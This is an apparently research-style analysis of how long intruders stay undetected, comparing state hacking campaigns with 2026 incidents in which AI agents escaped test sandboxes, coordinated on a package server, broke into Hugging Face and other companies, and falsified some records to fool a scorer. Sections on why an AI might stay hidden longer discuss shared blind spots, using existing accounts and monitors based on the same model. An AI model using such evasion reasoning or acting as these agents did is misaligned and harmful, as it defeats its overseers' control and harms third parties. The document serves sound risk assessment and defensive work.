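Based on the published ranges, an intrusion that was still hidden had a daily chance of detection of roughly 7.4 percent in the first week, 1.8 percent in the rest of the first month, 0.8 percent from then until six months, and 0.4 percent in the second half of the year. An intruder who has stayed hidden for the first month is therefore much harder to find than a new one.

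This could happen because intruders do less that might be noticed once they have established access, or because victims catch the careless ones first, leaving mostly careful ones. The second explanation would produce the pattern even if each intruder's chance of detection stayed constant. In either case, Rein's estimate of days or weeks could be right for most rogue AIs but far too short for the few that matter most.

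### If the intruder is in several places

An AI that can copy itself may hold several footholds, or places from which it can keep operating, and each one gives people another chance to notice it. Suppose people find each foothold independently, with a daily probability p and a median time of M days. With n footholds, the chance that all are still hidden after t days is (1 − p)ⁿᵗ, and the median time to the first discovery is M/n. For ten footholds with a 122-day median each, that is about 12 days. The chance that all ten are still hidden after 30 days is 18 percent, compared with 84 percent for a single foothold.

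Spreading out therefore does not increase the intruder's total hidden time before the first discovery. At a 0.57 percent daily chance of discovery, a single foothold lasts about 176 days on average. With ten footholds, the first discovery comes after about 18 days on average, so their combined hidden time is again about 176 days. Likewise, if each risky act carries its own independent chance of exposure, an AI that acts ten times as often will be exposed about ten times as soon. This supports Rein's argument that a rogue AI could not achieve much without taking many actions and getting caught.

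The weak point is the assumption that each foothold is detected independently of the others. Mandiant reports that some long-term intruders prefer network devices that cannot run the usual detection software. That software would miss all ten footholds on ten such devices, so defenders would have little more chance of discovering one of them than if there were only one.

Even a modest chance of a shared blind spot makes it much more likely that every foothold stays hidden. Suppose there is a one in four chance that all ten footholds share one, which would make them only as easy to find as a single foothold. The chance that all ten are still hidden after 30 days then rises from 18 to 35 percent. After 90 days it is about 15 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for independent footholds. Copies of one AI may be especially likely to share a blind spot because they are so alike.

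Finding every foothold can also take much longer than finding the first. If the first discovery didn't help people find the rest, the median time to find all ten would be about 476 days. Searching other computers for the same malicious program may miss some footholds. In the 2011 cases, Mandiant found malicious software on only 54 percent of the computers that intruders had used. At one technology company, it was on 12 of 63. Investigators identified the others from traces such as old commands and leftover files.

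A first discovery usually helps, because people start looking harder. Mandiant describes a company where criminals stole a large amount of customer data and then deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, a second group got into the same network through another employee's download. The security team was now on alert and stopped the intruders within two hours.

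## State intruders who stayed hidden for months or years

The longest intrusions barely affect the median duration, but they are the nearest precedents for an AI that tries to stay hidden. Governments and security companies have published histories of several, all carried out by groups that investigators link to foreign states. These cases are well known partly because they lasted so long, so they show how long a skilled intruder can hide but not how often one succeeds.

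### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that many companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Intruders got into SolarWinds and hid code, which investigators later named SUNBURST, in Orion's updates. Installing one of these updates could give the intruders access to a customer's network.

SolarWinds dated the start of the intrusion earlier as its investigation continued. In January 2021, its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. About four months later, the company reported that the intruders had used stolen credentials to study its systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, so they had been inside since January 2019 or earlier. It still didn't know exactly when or how they had got in. The intruders began adding SUNBURST to Orion in February 2020 and removed it in June.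 SolarWinds learned of the attack on December 12, 2020, at least 23 months after they first got in.

The US Department of Justice had seen a sign of the intrusion much earlier. In late May 2020, it noticed that a server running a trial version of Orion was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. According to the magazine WIRED, quoted in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023), the department asked Mandiant for help and also brought in Microsoft. The investigators suspected a flaw in Orion, but SolarWinds' engineers couldn't find one in their code. They may have been looking in the wrong place, because the intruders had left the stored source code alone and tampered only with the process that turns it into a finished program. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating in July with the question unresolved, and a month later the department bought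 Orion. WIRED also reports that the infected software reached Mandiant's own systems on July 28, at about the time Mandiant was helping the department.

An alert about a phone registration led to the intruders' discovery. In late November 2020, FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, saw that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Its chief executive told Congress that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out (Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). Staff followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone. More than 100 people worked on the investigation. On December 8, the company announced that a state had probably attacked it. It examined Orion only after exhausting almost every other lead, and found SUNBURST there.

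FireEye took two to three weeks to get from the alert to the cause, which it found more than six months after the Justice Department saw the strange traffic. But FireEye was an unusual victim because it makes software for investigating intrusions and could compare what it found with its records of 17 years of earlier cases. Mandia said that the other victims had no idea of the breach until the police or a business partner told them. Senator Mark Warner complained at a hearing that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had not detected the attack either (The Washington Times, 2021).

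### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organizations. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (February 2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reported signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The group used real accounts and tools already installed on the networks, and did little once inside apart from returning for fresh passwords. At one organization, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

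The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. This case resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn more closely than the others do. It also shows that people can discover such a plan before anyone carries it out, though in some networks discovery took five years or more.

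The advisory doesn't explain what gave the oldest intrusions away, but more is public about one small victim, the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts. According to the American Public Power Association, its manager, Nick Lawler, received a call on a Friday in November 2023 from a man who said he was from the FBI. The caller told him that the utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon, and asked him to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler thought it sounded like a scam. He called the local FBI office himself and still wasn't convinced until federal agents arrived on Monday. (The Record reports that the FBI called his assistant general manager, David Ketchen.)

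CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network* reports that the intruders had been in the utility's network since February 2023, about nine months before they were detected. The utility had installed a monitoring system from the security company Dragos in August but had not finished connecting it to Dragos's threat-hunting service. Dragos (2025) says the intruders wanted data on the utility's operational systems.

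If an AI's developer called a company to warn it about a rogue AI in its network, the company might have equally good reason to doubt the call.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state-backed group, broke into at least nine American telecom companies. Officials estimated that the campaign had gone undetected for months and had been under way for up to two years by December 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, said her agency had seen the group on federal networks before anyone found it in the telecom companies. Evidence from those networks allowed law enforcement to seek records about rented servers, which led investigators to the wider campaign, according to ID Tech Wire's *CISA Director Offers Further Details About Salt Typhoon Attacks*. The article adds that 80 other telecom firms reported breaches.

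This history is less complete than the others because neither article explains what CISA first noticed. The campaign continued after it was exposed. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups overlapping with Salt Typhoon were seeking long-term access to networks around the world (CISA, 2025). O'Donnell-Welch (2025) notes in *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* that the intruders had considerable success with flaws that were already public, so intruders can stay hidden for a long time without a sophisticated break-in.

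### BRICKSTORM and two cases from 2026

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google and Mandiant, found that intruders using the BRICKSTORM program went undetected for an average of 393 days. The victims included law firms and technology companies, and Google suspects groups linked to China. The intruders favoured network appliances, which are specialized devices such as firewalls. Companies often leave these devices off their equipment lists, and security teams often don't monitor them.

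Some victims found BRICKSTORM by searching their backups for traces that Mandiant had identified elsewhere. In several cases the intruders had deleted the program from the live system, so only a backup still contained it. At one company the intruders installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months later. CyberScoop reports that defenders detected the campaign in the summer of 2025, although Mandiant had been responding to these intrusions since March. CyberScoop also dates one related group's activity to at least 2022.

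*From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* (Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, February 2026) describes a previously unknown flaw in a Dell product that a related group had exploited since at least mid-2024. Mandiant found the flaw while examining devices it already knew were infected. The group had replaced BRICKSTORM with a newer program in September 2025, the month of Google's first report. Mandiant cannot tell whether the group had planned the switch or was reacting to the investigators.

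In September 2025, the security firm Volexity found another BRICKSTORM intrusion, in which a storage appliance at an unnamed organization was contacting an address unrelated to its manufacturer (Volexity, as reported by The Hacker News, June 2026). The intruders had been in parts of the organization's systems for at least 18 months, according to VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*.

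### What the cases have in common

| Case | First known access | Discovery | Time hidden | Who noticed, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January 2019 or earlier | December 2020 | At least 23 months | FireEye, another victim, through a phone registration |
| Volt Typhoon, oldest cases | Early 2019 or before | By February 2024 | At least 5 years | US agencies; first signal not public |
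| Volt Typhoon, Littleton | February 2023 | November 2023 | About 9 months | The FBI, which called the utility |
| Salt Typhoon, US telecoms | About late 2022 at the earliest | 2024 | Up to 2 years | CISA, through federal networks |
| BRICKSTORM | Varies | From March 2025 | 393 days on average | Varies; some victims searched backups |
| Volexity's case | About March 2024 or earlier | September 2025 | At least 18 months | Volexity, through traffic from a storage device |

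Visible damage doesn't seem to have exposed any of these intruders. Most used genuine credentials, so much of what they did looked like an employee's work. In the BRICKSTORM cases, they also used equipment that nobody was monitoring. Outsiders found the intruders in most cases, and some of the signals were so minor that a busy employee could reasonably have ignored them.

Luck certainly played a part in the discovery, but having the best clue wasn't enough. The Justice Department saw traffic from the infected program itself and called in two leading companies, and still didn't find the cause. FireEye started with only a phone registration, but it had the people and the evidence to keep investigating, and the intruders were unlucky to have chosen it as a victim.

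Some discoveries helped other victims more than others did. The intruders had put the same code in every infected copy of Orion, so FireEye could tell everyone what to look for one day after it informed SolarWinds. With BRICKSTORM, Yoder and colleagues never found the same malicious file or control address at two victims, so each organization had to search for patterns of behaviour. Copies of one AI might well behave alike but write different code each time. Catching one would then help people find the others, but more slowly than in the SolarWinds case.

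### Why an AI might stay hidden longer

An AI agent working inside its developer's network already has an account. It would not need to register a phone, contact an unfamiliar address or keep stealing passwords, so it could avoid the signals that exposed the SolarWinds intruders and those in Volexity's case. It would need these steps only to go beyond its existing access or leave the network. Staff also expect agents to read files and run commands at any hour, which makes unusual activity harder to identify.

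An AI could also benefit from patience, since it doesn't get bored and waiting costs it little if its developer is paying for the computers. But its developer may replace it within months, far short of five years. A copy running elsewhere could last longer, though it would fall further behind the models available to the people looking for it.

It is harder to judge whether an AI would be as skilled as state groups. They were probably much better at avoiding detection than the models METR assessed in early 2026, but that gap may not last. Salt Typhoon broke into networks using publicly known flaws, which suggests that an AI could get into many networks without exceptional ability, though staying hidden afterwards is a separate skill.

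### Why people might find an AI sooner

An AI needs far more computing power than a spy's program does. A leading AI model can't run on a firewall, as BRICKSTORM can, so an AI that used a firewall as a foothold would still have to run somewhere else. If one copy of the model needs a server that rents for $20 an hour, running it for 393 days would cost about $190,000, and running 1,000 copies for that long would cost about $190 million. A large developer might overlook one misused server among tens of thousands, but it would probably notice a thousand. Outside the developer's network, somebody would have to pay for the servers, or the AI would have to steal computing power from owners who might notice.

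The developer may also have a written record of what the AI did. The SolarWinds investigators had no access to the intruders' notes, but Anthropic only had to search its own transcripts, so much of the delay was the time before anyone thought to look. Records may help even when the intruder is a human criminal. Kutscher describes malicious programs that query a language model while they run, and if a company hosts that model, it can log the requests. But if a model copied itself to other machines, its developer would have no such record of what it did afterward.

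Spreading to many places would also expose an AI sooner, unless the same gap in monitoring hid all its footholds. BRICKSTORM's operators typically worked through one main foothold and kept two or more in reserve. An AI that limited itself to so few footholds would be harder to catch than one that spread widely, but it would achieve less.

Defenders can also use AI, which may help most with tedious checks like the one that exposed the SolarWinds intruders. Few companies have the staff to ask about every newly registered phone, but an AI system could check them all and pass any unusual ones to a person. It might also have helped the Justice Department's investigators compare the finished version of Orion with its source code. But attackers will have similar tools, and a monitoring system based on the same model as the rogue AI might miss the same things, or even help it.

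### Why espionage is a poor model for an AI that must grow

These spies could stay hidden largely because they needed to do little. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* reports Mandia's testimony that the intruders were active for three hours one day and a couple of hours about a week later. At roughly 2.5 hours a week, an intruder who stayed for 393 days would be active for about 140 hours. An AI working around the clock would reach that total in about six days, and ten copies would reach it in about 14 hours.

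If the risk of exposure depended only on hours of activity, a busy AI would therefore face as much risk in less than a week as a spy does in more than a year. The comparison is crude because an hour of reading files in an assigned account is much less risky than an hour of breaking into new systems. But the result is close to David Rein's estimate, and it helps explain how his estimate can be right even though spies have stayed hidden for much longer.

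An AI that needed money or computing power would have to take things whose loss people would notice. It would be more like a criminal gang than like Volt Typhoon, and gangs rely more on speed than on concealment. Kutscher reports that in 2022 the criminals who first broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand it over to a second group, but in 2025 the median was 22 seconds. A rogue AI that worked as quickly might get what it needed before anyone investigated, even if it stayed hidden only briefly.

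Espionage is an even worse guide to an AI that acts openly, for example by shutting down a power station. People would know at once that something was wrong, but they would still need time to work out who or what was responsible. FireEye inferred from the intruders' discipline, novel techniques and pursuit of specific information that a state had attacked it. A capable AI might show the same traits, and investigators who reasoned the same way could easily blame a foreign government.

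## The OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion, step by step

OpenAI calls the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorization. The public record is unusually full because both companies published timelines and outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack, and the second time they correctly traced the activity to AI agents. But OpenAI didn't learn that its own models had broken into Hugging Face until July 20, nine days after they got in.

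### What happened, and who noticed

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, to measure the most they could do. The test environments were meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but the agents shared an internal server that supplied software packages. They learned to leave messages for each other on this server, and later to reach the internet through it. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be especially persistent carried out most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

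The trouble began in the spring, during training runs that had nothing to do with ExploitGym. The dates below are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Wrote a first file to the package server | No known response |
| May 8 | One agent tried to get around the block on internet access and failed | No known response |
| May 12–13 | Left notes for each other on the server, which became a message board | No known response |
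| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server | Around this date, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| June 26 | Took administrator control of the server | No known response |
| June 27 | Continued their test run | Responders investigated an alert and traced it to the test; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the compromise and took the server offline |
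| July 6–7 | Tried to reach outside addresses and failed | OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online and resumed the tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | No known response |
| July 9–10 | Broke into an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal; found Hugging Face credentials exposed online | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
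| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 17 | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | | The two companies made the link |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

May 8 is the usual starting date. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. OpenAI's list of events also includes the April 20 file but doesn't explain what the agent was trying to do, so May 8 is the better date for the first known attempt to get around a limit.

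### Missed signals at OpenAI

OpenAI has not explained what the internal team did after it saw the activity in late May. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had known about the internet access since then. At least one team knew, but the information apparently didn't reach the people who later had to respond. The outside researchers examined only the period from June 26 to July 13, so the account of these earlier signals comes from OpenAI alone.

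Because the signal in May was missed, a more capable model probably learned the overlooked behaviour, which wouldn't have happened with human intruders. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training the persistent model on June 11, and that model had access to the same server and could benefit from the messages that earlier agents had left there. When testing resumed in July, agents running on this model found a new way to exchange messages within about a day.

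On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. Within about a day of the agents taking control of the server, then, responders had detected unauthorized activity and attributed it to AI agents. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the staff may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, where agents are meant to look for weaknesses. More monitoring wouldn't have helped, because the responders already had the important facts and misjudged how serious they were.

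The agents next drew attention when they used the package server so heavily that it failed late on July 4. Responders examined it the next day and found a user account and software that the agents had added. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* notes that OpenAI locked the server down without understanding the full scale of the activity.

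OpenAI had treated the incident mainly as a flaw in a server. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. The repair had closed one route but didn't deal with the agents that had used it. An agent that still can't solve its task may look for another way around the restrictions.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) both conclude that OpenAI missed several chances to act. A New York Times investigation, published by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, found that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the newest models were poorly monitored during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release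 the models on time. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously.

These criticisms were made with hindsight, as was OpenAI's own admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts its staff investigated that spring and rightly dismissed. Letting one run continue is understandable if there were thousands of these alerts, but much harder to defend if there were five.

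OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions. It says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company is judging the system on an attack it already understands. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity behind an alert if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may matter more than the extra monitoring, because an earlier page might have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on June 27.

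### How Hugging Face caught the agents

The agents first got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11. The last action investigators recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore took about 58 hours to detect the attack and shut the agents out, far less than Mandiant's 14-day median for detection alone.

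AI helped detect the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and that it discovered the attack by connecting several of them. But the attack could have been detected sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several monitoring systems had produced signals, but the company's tools didn't combine them or raise their priority during the attack. TryHackMe, a security training site, adds that the system never alerted the on-call team, which delayed the response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

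Weekends may have been part of the problem at both companies. OpenAI's alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 also came on weekends. That could easily be a coincidence, but agents work just as fast on weekends, when fewer people are usually on duty.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Its first attempts failed because the commercial providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A smaller company might not have had the hardware to run it. AI analysis also mattered because a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the attacking agents had taken, according to noze.

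By July 16, Hugging Face was confident that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. It didn't know which model the system used, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". Jailbreaking a model means tricking it into ignoring its safety rules. Both possibilities suggested misuse by a human attacker who had chosen a model and directed it at Hugging Face. The company had correctly identified AI agents within about five days, but its statement didn't raise the possibility that a developer had lost control of a test.

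### How the two companies made the link

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had developed the agents that carried out the attack, but neither company knew what had happened until three days later.

On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left on the package server. OpenAI's staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. They preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in those files. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two while responding to its own break-in.

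This suggested, but didn't prove, that the companies were investigating the same incident. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its investigation, which made the connection much more certain. Hugging Face therefore already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, although OpenAI doesn't say when anyone at Hugging Face noticed it.

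The companies were lucky to make the link so soon. The July 19 alert concerned a separate attack, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped after July 13, OpenAI would have had much less reason to search their files. Hugging Face might still have identified OpenAI from the server name, but that could have taken longer. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI's message about the credentials would at least have given it a reason to look.

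On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that an AI agent system was responsible but could not yet say whose it was. The owner's identity could have mattered a great deal. Schneier (2026) argues in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

Stopping the agents also took time. On July 19, OpenAI took its first steps to stop the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down the unreleased family of models behind the Hugging Face attack, but it then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29.

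### Nine days or 73

The length of the delay depends on where the count begins.

| Starting point | Date | Days until July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First known attempt to get around a limit | May 8 | 73 |
| An internal team sees some of the activity | About May 26 | About 55 |
| Responders investigate an alert and the run continues | June 27 | 23 |
| Responders find the compromised server | July 5 | 15 |
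| Agents regain internet access | July 8 | 12 |
| Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face | July 11 | 9 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | July 16 | 4 |

If the count starts with serious harm to an outside company, the best figure is nine days. Hugging Face took two or three days to detect the agents and shut them out. About three days later, it announced that AI agents were responsible, and the companies took another four days to find out whose agents they were.

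The start of outside harm could also reasonably be dated earlier, to May 13, when an agent used somebody else's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a file. That was 68 days before the companies made the link. On May 26, agents used other exposed credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July breach, but both incidents involved unsanctioned actions on another company's service.

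The 73-day figure covers the same behaviour in different agents, not one intruder that stayed hidden throughout. The agent that failed on May 8 was working on a different task in a different run, and most of the agents in the attack used a model that OpenAI had not started training by then. The figure is therefore a poor equivalent of dwell time, but it may still be a useful measure for AI, because shutting down one agent doesn't remove the same tendency from others.

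The 23 days after the June alert are the most informative about recognition, since responders already knew that AI agents were behind the activity. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started later. But if staff had treated the alert as a sign of a wider problem, they might have kept the tests from resuming on July 7.

### How much work the agents could do in that time

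The attack involved far more agents than most human hacking groups have members. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it.

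Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between July 9 at 02:28 and July 13 at 14:14, according to the technical timeline that Schneier quotes. That is about 3,900 actions a day for four and a half days. At the same rate, the agents would take about 55,000 actions in 14 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025, and nearly 480,000 in 122 days, the median for espionage.

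A person entering one command a minute for eight hours a day would take 480 actions a day. At that rate, they would need about 37 working days to match what the agents did in four and a half days, and about 115 to reach 55,000 actions. A dwell time that seems short for a human intruder could therefore be long enough for a group of agents to do work that would take a person months.

The agents' pace varied a lot. According to noze, they took 3,779 actions on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. They spent the first two days preparing. From the start of July 11 to the end of the attack, they averaged about 4,900 actions a day. At that rate, they would take nearly 69,000 actions in 14 days.

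Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face found most of these actions failed and "went nowhere". But even if nine in ten failed, 14 days at the average rate would produce about 5,500 successful actions. Those that succeeded took the agents from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, compared with the five to seven days that Mandiant's red teams need, though the red teams' objectives may be harder.

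The count is incomplete because it includes only what investigators could recover, and it excludes most of what the agents did inside OpenAI's test environment. The evidence about the stolen data is limited too. The logs that Hugging Face reviewed showed no bulk copying, but as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, this doesn't prove that nothing left its systems.

The agents may not have been able to keep up this pace for two weeks. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and a rogue AI elsewhere would have to find its own. A large share of them also stopped at about the same time early on July 12, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know why. Activity on the message board had therefore already fallen considerably when Hugging Face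 shut out the remaining agents. The attack might have lasted longer, or done more damage, if the coordinators had kept running.

### How far one case generalizes

Nine days is probably too short an estimate for an AI trying to stay hidden, because these agents had no long-term plan to hide from people. They were trying to pass their tests, although investigators disagree about what they were looking for at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but these were small trials of ways to fool the test's automated scorer. A system trying to avoid notice would have had good reason not to overload a server or leave stolen credentials where its developer could find them.

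The reduced safeguards make the case a poor guide to how often AI agents will attack other companies. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same tests when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. It also found that the automatic review system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But the failure to recognize the problem is still relevant, because companies test their most capable models before release, often with safeguards off. A model could well first show dangerous behavior in a test like this one.

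The hacking test may have delayed recognition by providing an innocent explanation for suspicious behaviour. Staff would probably be quicker to stop an agent that normally answers customers' questions if it began scanning a network. But OpenAI controlled the agents' computers and kept their transcripts, and a company using someone else's AI might lack those advantages.

A single case can prove that a leading AI company may see warning signs for weeks without recognizing the danger, but it can't establish how long recognition usually takes. If the chance of recognition is the same every day, as in the simple model of human intruders above, one observed delay of nine days gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the median delay of about two days to eight months.

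## Other AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

After OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, other organizations found that agents they were testing had behaved similarly. By September 18, 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had all reported or confirmed such incidents, and independent researchers had traced two more to OpenAI's agents. Where the dates are public, people took between three days and about seven months to recognize the incidents. AISI was the quickest because it noticed odd network traffic while its test was still running. The slowest case went unnoticed until the developer reviewed old records.

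| Case | First act (2026) | First signal | Recognition | Who noticed | Did the victim know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11 | About May 26, inside OpenAI | July 20 | Hugging Face, then both companies | Yes, but not whose agents they were |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April at the earliest | PyPI's removal of a package; none known for the other two | July 24 | Anthropic, by searching old test runs | Two had noticed nothing; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on July 30 |
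| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | None known | August | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | Not public |
| AISI | July 25 | A maintainer's objection and a network alert, by July 28 | July 28 | AISI's security team | The maintainer refused the code |
| Meta | Not public | Not public | By August 5 | Not public | Not public |
| Google | May | Not public | Probably by late July | Possibly Irregular, a testing firm | Google says it made sure all three knew, but not when |
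| German wiki | May 24 | June 2 | By September 4 | A moderator, then outside researchers | The moderator saw the posts and deleted some |
| RubyGems | May 5 or 11 | May 11 | By September 11 | RubyGems and a security firm, then outside researchers | Yes, but not that AI agents were responsible |

The dates for Anthropic and AISI come from their own reports. Google confirmed only the month, and Meta did not date the break-in in its August statements. The dates for the wiki and RubyGems, a public registry of code for the Ruby programming language, come mostly from outside researchers and people who dealt with the activity at the time.

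### How one company's alert led to other discoveries

On July 23, Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs for break-ins by AI models. It saw signs of them that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By July 24 it had identified three break-ins. The earliest happened in April, so it had gone unrecognized for 85 to 114 days, depending on its exact date.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, noticed what the models were doing, even though one model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet. The malicious package on PyPI came closest to exposing a model. Anthropic believes the systems that ran it all belonged to security companies that inspect new packages, but apparently none of these companies traced it to an AI. PyPI removed the package, but the model kept going and was preparing another when its session timed out.

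Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, and Meta and Google may have learned of theirs as a result. Irregular says it told all the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

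Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, but by early December it had apparently not done so. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta asking for a time-stamped timeline from the first anomalous action to detection, which would give at least the first part of the recognition delay.

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May. Google confirmed this on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal reported it (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google hadn't thought the incidents warranted public disclosure, because the model had stopped by itself and done no harm. If Google learned of them from Irregular, it knew about seven weeks before the public did, though it may have known earlier.

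If Irregular's warning alerted Meta and Google, their discoveries trace back to alerts at Hugging Face one weekend in July. Those alerts led to a public disclosure, which helped OpenAI recognize its own agents. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search, and Anthropic's search led to Irregular. The cases therefore seem to be stronger evidence than they are that AI companies will find such incidents independently. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the break-ins of April and May might have stayed unknown for much longer.

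### An alert during the test at AISI

On the morning of Tuesday, July 28, AISI's own security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says the staff running the test began to review the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had started on Saturday, July 25.

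Attribution was easy because the alert came from a machine that AISI was using to test AI agents. The freight company's administrator would have found it much harder. AISI's staff also acted on what they found, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff had let their test continue on June 27. It probably helped that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only a week earlier.

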